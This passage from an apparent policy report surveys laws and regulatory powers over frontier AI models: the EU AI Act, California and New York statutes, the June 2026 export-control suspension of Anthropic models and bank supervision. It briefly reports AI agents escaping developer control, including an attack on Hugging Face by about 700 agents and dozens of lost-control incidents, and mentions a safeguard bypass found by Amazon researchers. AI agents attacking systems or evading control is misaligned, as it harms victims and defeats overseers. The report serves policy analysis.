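But Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and it would have most reason to do so if a finding threatened an important release. Even a cooperative company can limit an audit by withdrawing a question, as Anthropic did with the check on its computing power. METR could report that Anthropic had dropped the check, but an examiner with a legal right to the figures could have finished it.

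## Which laws let a public authority inspect or withdraw a frontier model?

METR had to accept Anthropic's terms because no US law gives an outside evaluator the right to see a developer's records. US officials don't have much more access. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws aimed at the most capable models, but the three state laws mainly require developers to report on themselves. The EU and South Korea also let officials investigate and order changes, and only the EU clearly has the power to order a developer to withdraw a model because it is dangerous.

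### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, so notice can arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

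Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Under the code, signatories must always assess four risks, including cyber offence. They have two days to report an incident in which their model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a term that in EU law can cover banking and clearing systems.

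The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, usually starting with a demand for documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, even if it does not suspect a breach. It may appoint outside experts and demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including access to source code. This is much closer to a bank examination than METR's access at Anthropic is, because the developer cannot drop a question it dislikes. But Article 92 covers access to models and does not mention entering offices or questioning staff, so the AI Office might find it harder than METR's embedded team to learn how a company uses a model internally.

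Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the Act's terms, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes the model away from people who already have it. The Commission may request safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Withdrawal and recall do not require such a finding and need only be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

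The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request, withholds documents or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as credit scoring, but not the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

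The Act has two important gaps for a financial authority. First, a recall covers only the EU, so a bank in Frankfurt could lose access to a model that criminals elsewhere still use. Second, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore have no power over a model that a company uses only internally, such as those that found weaknesses in internet cryptography in December.

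### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers some of those internal models, but only by requiring reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to test a model, delay its release or order its withdrawal.

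The release report is compulsory only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, so the company could have released them without a report. The threshold probably excludes more models than lawmakers intended.

SB 53 followed the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended "trust but verify". The law requires little verification, because a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but does not have to let a state official check the result. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws that begin to address this. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the application rules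 for SB 813 and until 1 December 2027 to complete the preparatory work for AB 1405.

These laws will create approved auditors before any frontier developer has to hire one. In the same order, officials asked experts whether the state should place these auditors inside the laboratories, and whether the definition of a critical safety incident should include more cases of lost control, such as those that developers had recently reported. The second question suggests that officials doubted whether SB 53 covered the most alarming events of the summer.

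California sued OpenAI over one of those events, the July attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents, under older and more general laws. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit of 16 November relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. It seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices.

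General law may therefore give California more power than SB 53 does. The Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The complaint alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. A judge could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which no official can do under SB 53. But this route is slow, because the state sued four months after the attack and still has to prove its case. It would not help a bank much if the bank needed a dangerous model held back for sixty days.

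### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, prohibited large developers from deploying some dangerous models. It also required them to give state officials their safety protocols on request, with redactions only where federal law required them, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

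Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the text with one modelled on SB 53 and removed the prohibition on deployment and the duty to keep repeatable test records.

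The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires much the same frameworks and release reports. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

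The law also creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to receive the reports. DIGIT can write rules that require further reports, for example about what happened after an incident, but it cannot demand access to a model or order a developer to change one. When Hochul signed the original bill, *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) said that the office would "evaluate large AI developers". Under the amended text, it will mostly review the information they submit.

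A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Although this resembles a licence, the law requires only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and gives DIGIT no grounds to reject a statement because the model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

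For other violations, the state's Attorney General can seek larger but still modest penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. These violations include a developer breaking its own safety framework. If Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, promised never to release a model that could break into payment systems and then released Heron anyway, the RAISE Act would let the state fine Alder but not stop the release. Alder could also change the promise before the release, if it published the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

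### Which dangers to banks the state laws cover

New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers only some financial disasters. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. Property includes intangible property, so an AI agent that stole $2 billion from a bank without being instructed to would probably count. The definition excludes falls in share prices, even if news of a break-in reduced the value of bank shares by $100 billion.

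The definition is also poorly suited to the cyber threat that worries central banks. It covers expert help from a model to a user making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" or evades the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang used Heron to find a flaw in a payments program but directed each stage of the attack itself, the attack might fall outside the definition however much the gang stole.

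Alder could then reasonably leave that danger out of its reports to DIGIT. California's definition is almost identical. A financial authority that wanted early warning of such attacks would need a broader definition, even if it never sought the power to restrict models.

### Why a financial regulator runs New York's AI office

DIGIT is part of the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The earlier version of the RAISE Act relied on the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. State officials presented the change as building on the department's existing work, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department can now oversee any large AI developer, including one outside financial services.

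Since 2017 the department's cybersecurity rules have required the firms it supervises to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same period that the RAISE Act gives AI developers. Those firms also pay for their own supervision, as AI developers will. Lawmakers may have chosen the department as much for its working system of registration, fees and confidential reports as for any special danger that AI poses to banks, since financial stability is not among the risks that the law defines.

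Even so, the arrangement could help banks, because the staff who receive confidential reports on frontier models will answer to the same superintendent as bank supervisors. DIGIT must limit access to reports on internal use to authorised staff, but the law does not prevent the superintendent from authorising a bank supervisor who needs to know. That supervisor could then use the department's existing powers to tell banks to speed up a repair.

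The office is still small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September: Marc Gilman, a lawyer from the department, who will run it. The registration portal opened on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). On 17 November, the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). DIGIT's first annual report is not due until 2028.

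### Sharing reports through a system for financial regulators

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing New York's confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Like Apollo, Narayan is concerned about models that laboratories use only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released. Other states would struggle to learn about such a model from products on the market.

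New York would not need a new law to share reports through a secure channel, because the RAISE Act already lets DIGIT send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies at its discretion. The shared reports would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. A common channel would mean that states don't each have to build their own, and it could reach bank supervisors who would otherwise learn about a dangerous capability from the news.

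The proposal would spread information without adding power to act on it. The developer writes the reports, DIGIT cannot inspect the model to check them, and a state that received a worrying report would have to rely on its own laws. Sharing the reports more widely also creates more places where a description of a dangerous capability could leak. Still, the reports could be useful even if nobody restricted the model, because supervisors can tell banks to prepare without having authority over the developer.

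### What Hochul meant by a kill switch

The RAISE Act does not provide for a kill switch. When Hochul announced Gilman's appointment on 21 September, she said that future protections could include "AI kill switches if they're deemed feasible". *New York's New AI Compliance Office Could Explore 'Kill Switch'* (Justin, 2026) notes that it was unclear how one would work. DIGIT probably could not introduce one by itself, because its power to make rules covers only the Act's existing duties and further reporting.

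The phrase can mean a technical control that lets a developer stop its own model, or a legal power for the state to order the developer to use that control. Without the legal power, the company decides whether to stop the model. The power is of little use, however, if the company cannot carry out the order.

In his September order, Newsom asked about a technical control for shutting models down, reviving part of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The advice he published in November recommends that developers have verified shutdown procedures and that the state have the legal power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The legal power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong,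 according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

As of 5 December this was only advice, and California's legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

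Illinois is the third state to enact a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with those of California and New York as legislation about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

### Restriction powers in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other conditions. The science ministry can demand documents, send officials to investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The ministry must find a breach of the law before it can restrict a model, and cannot act merely because the model is dangerous. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

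China's power to block an AI service is stronger and does not depend on a compute threshold. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and in practice needs official approval before launch. Officials can inspect the service, ask about its training data and suspend it if the provider refuses to correct a serious problem. However, the measures mainly protect the state's control of information. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they might not cover a model capable of hacking into banks until its launch.

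Italy has used privacy law to restrict AI services. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until it made changes that satisfied the authority. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These orders show that a regulator with clear authority can interrupt a major AI service within days. But the legal grounds for acting may be unrelated to the danger a model poses. A privacy regulator could not have restricted ChatGPT just because it was good at hacking.

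### The powers compared

| Law | Threshold | Inspection | Restriction | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add models | Documents, access to the model, source code | Restrict, withdraw or recall within the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | None, only reports | None | $1 million per violation |
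| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | None, only reports | None on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus other conditions | Documents and investigations by officials | Order to stop or correct a violation | 30 million won |
| China's interim measures | Services offered to the public, whatever their capability | Assessment before launch, inspection afterwards | Refusal of approval, suspension | Set by other laws |

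China has used its power to delay releases. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public only on 31 August 2023, after the authorities approved it. The European Commission does not appear to have ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the four months since it gained the power, although an evaluation or a private dialogue with a developer could be under way. South Korea's ministry does not seem to have used its power to stop a frontier model either. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and California's includes no power to restrict models.

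In June 2026, the US government used export controls to have two frontier models suspended. Congress designed these controls mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals.

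## What happened when the US government suspended two frontier models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public already used. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

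### The order of 2 June and the release of Fable 5

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers developers a voluntary government review of their most capable models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator, but Tech Policy Press notes that the final text ruled this out. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review.

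The order directed the Treasury Secretary to help design the review and, within 30 days, set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The text in the Federal Register also left every agency's existing legal powers intact. So although the order created no licensing requirement, it did not stop the Commerce Department from imposing one under export law.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, before the review existed. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards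 before launch. Nobody found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic warned that someone probably would in time.

The government had therefore already taken part in a voluntary audit of Fable 5, but it had no agreement with Anthropic on how serious a flaw would have to be before the model was taken off the market.

Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on Washington Post reporting to describe a later dispute over Glasswing. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected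 one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Days after the release, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. On 11 June Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

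Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could threaten the global financial system. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy told him that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern. Amazon had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate a problem at a company it partly owned, which makes its concern more credible. But Jassy's remark gave little support for singling out Anthropic.

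The next day officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning of a national security problem. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, and both models were offline worldwide by 10 pm. Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, so Anthropic had good reason to comply before disputing the order.

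### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). This letter instead covered every foreign national.

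The suspension also covered foreigners inside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A French engineer working in Chicago could no longer use Fable 5, and neither could Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could keep researchers who might fix a problem from working on it.

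Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality on a Friday evening. It could obey only by shutting out Americans too.

The order was poorly suited to protecting banks. Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, rather than any risk to financial stability, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied more narrowly, and an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 against a bank.

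### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on social media. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials had reluctantly imposed controls. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, which would still have given the company less than a day. Their account conflicts with Anthropic's, which describes a 90-minute deadline and no warning, although hours of calls may have preceded the deadline.

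Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed no unusual capabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says the weaker models it tested, including some from other developers, could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to limit attackers, because the other models stayed on sale.

Neither side was neutral. Anthropic was losing business on its best product while preparing to go public, and the administration had taken an unprecedented step against a company it was already fighting in court. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

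Security experts outside the company mostly thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said they concerned defensive work, not mass exploitation. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reports that they argued the models were not uniquely good at this work. Many of the signatories presumably want access to such models for their own work, but they are also best able to judge whether the finding was unusual.

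Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly made the suspension necessary, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

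The government may have had evidence that the public did not see. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. If confirmed, use by such a group would make the government's case much stronger, because it would connect the bypass to the military risk in Lutnick's letter.

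The bypass also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards. A better explanation is that officials had doubts about who those users were. The bypass probably gave the government an opportunity to impose controls that parts of it already wanted.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible". The dispute is mainly about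 whether these powers apply when someone sends a model a question and gets an answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to think that access to Fable 5 is not a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Its rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

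The department's own past advice supports this view. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that already exist.

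The government's best argument is that some of a model's answers could be exports, even if not every conversation is an export of the model. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein notes that these items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer from Fable 5 telling a foreign user how to build such a tool could therefore be an export. Officials cannot know in advance which answers will be dangerous, so if they do not trust the safeguards, they have to cut off access to prevent such exports.

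The government could also point to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, so access to a model can transfer part of what makes it valuable. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The government's argument is fairly simple when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology.

The letter did not make this case well. It named the two models but not their answers, and Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the military intelligence rule against all foreigners, regardless of country. The government might reply that a Chinese agency can open an account through another country. That would be a good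 reason for stricter customer checks, but a weaker one for a worldwide ban. Based on the published arguments, the department's position looks sound for the weights, arguable for some answers and weak for ordinary use.

The Treasury had no obviously better power of its own. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the legal basis for using sanctions is even weaker than for using export controls.

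Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

### What banks and other customers lost

No bank appears to have reported that the shutdown caused a breakdown in payments or lending. This is partly because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time for most banks to have tested it and put it into an important service. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, also kept working.

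Security teams probably lost more. The first Glasswing partners included American financial firms, and any that had moved to Mythos 5 lost access to it while they were still repairing their software.

Some companies had connected Fable 5 to their software or set their systems to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised such companies to find every connection, including indirect ones through suppliers, and to check whether a replacement met their industry's rules. For a bank, approving a replacement could take longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

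Customers also had little legal protection. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane explains that many contracts compensate customers for short outages or let them leave after very long ones, but that this 18-day outage fell between the two. The firm recommends that future contracts specify who bears the cost when a government removes a model.

Foreign customers had even less influence over the decision. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and politicians in France called for AI that a foreign government could not switch off. Bank supervisors in London and Paris had no formal part in the decision, even though it took a model away from firms they oversee.

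### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed barred, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

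Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By the time Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of approved American organisations. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

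In return, according to DW, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

These promises probably matter more than the classifier. The order of 2 June had only invited developers to submit models for review. Anthropic was now promising to submit its models to a department that could cut off its products again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, whose full terms remained undisclosed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile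 truce".

### The changes to OpenAI's Sol

On 25 June, as OpenAI was about to release its own new model family, GPT-5.6, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, and said it was doing so at the government's request.

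Sol had not reached the "critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government was therefore more cautious than the developer's threshold required. This may have been reasonable, since developers choose their own thresholds.

OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after what Quartz (2026) describes as approval from the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He also praised the government's technical abilities. His account of the changes is too vague to show whether they made Sol safer, and he had an interest in staying on good terms with officials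 whose approval the company might need again. In June, OpenAI had said that such reviews were not sustainable.

The 13-day delay before release did much less damage than a sudden shutdown, because no customers relied on Sol yet. However, the request was not backed by a formal order, so OpenAI had nothing to challenge in court.

The request was also less voluntary than it looked. Refusing would have been risky two weeks after the action against Anthropic, and officials later made that connection. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. An unnamed official had told Axios in June that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. This amounted to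 compulsory review above a capability threshold, although no statute set the threshold and developers could not look up where it lay.

### Notice, evidence, proportion and appeal

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when the government had first raised its concern with Anthropic, whether the company had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when the suspension ended. A law giving a regulator power over frontier models would have to settle most of these questions in advance.

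The 2018 Act requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler told the committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not need one. He may be right about the letters, but that does not settle whether Lutnick could skip these steps while also relying on the Act's emerging technology section. Kessler added that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

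A 90-minute deadline could be justified if criminals were already using a model to attack a payment system. If people could get the same help from other models, as Anthropic's tests indicate, giving the company several days to build its classifier would have added little danger. Evidence of Chinese use might have justified acting faster, but officials could have shown it to Anthropic in confidence.

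The government also had milder options. It could have started with the list of approved users that it adopted on 26 June, which would have kept Mythos 5 available to American companies repairing their software. It could have ordered Anthropic to add a safeguard by a fixed date and suspended Fable 5 only if the company failed to do so. If Amodei did refuse to fix the bypass, as Sacks says, the case for suspending Fable 5 is stronger, but his refusal would not justify cutting off Mythos 5 as well.

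Spencer Fane notes that the letter ending the controls set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation. It was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round and could send a team of engineers to Washington within two days. A small developer in the same position might have gone out of business before a court heard its case.

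In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. In their letter, the security experts asked for public rule-making and enough time to fix problems, according to Defense One (2026). A company that expects to pass such assessments might gain from a law that burdens its rivals, but the experts had less to gain and asked for much the same thing.

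Interest in legislation grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the four who had questioned Lutnick, announced a bill on kill switches for powerful AI systems. Lieu cited the break-in and the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. A plan for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA also followed. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models but doubted that more regulation would by itself make the country safer.

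The clear advantage of his bureau's approach was speed. A law could preserve that speed by letting officials suspend a model immediately for a few days, but requiring them to show their evidence to a judge or independent panel, in secret if necessary, before extending the suspension. Under such a rule, someone outside the dispute would have examined Amazon's findings in mid-June.

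## What can financial regulators already do about the AI that banks and markets use?

A bank supervisor can make a bank stop using an AI model, but none could have ordered the June suspension of Fable 5. In some countries, supervisors can also inspect the company that supplies the model. Market regulators can require brokers and exchanges to block orders, whether a person or a machine placed them. Lawmakers designed most of these powers for ordinary software, and the powers apply to a frontier model only where financial firms use it.

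### Supervising the bank

A supervisor can make a bank stop using an AI model without a law on AI. US regulators can order a bank to stop any "unsafe or unsound" practice, and the order can require the bank to cancel a contract. Normally the bank gets notice and a hearing first. If the practice is likely to weaken the bank or harm its depositors, regulators can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to lift it.

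Everyday supervision is milder. Examiners criticise the problems they find, and published guidance sets out what banks and examiners can expect. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies issued new guidance on the statistical models that banks use to set credit limits or estimate losses, replacing a text from 2011. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a careful bank as one that tests a model before use, checks that the underlying theory is sound, compares predictions with outcomes, and makes somebody responsible. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys.

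However, the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a formula that scores loan applicants but not an agent that reads the score and pays out the loan. Even for the formula, it sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

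This is a gap in guidance, and regulators still have the legal power to stop a dangerous agent. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* adds that the agencies still expect a bank's existing governance to shape its controls on generative and agentic AI. But an examiner who wants a bank to fix an agent before it causes a loss has no agreed standard to cite. The Bank of England's 2023 model-risk principles contain no such exclusion.

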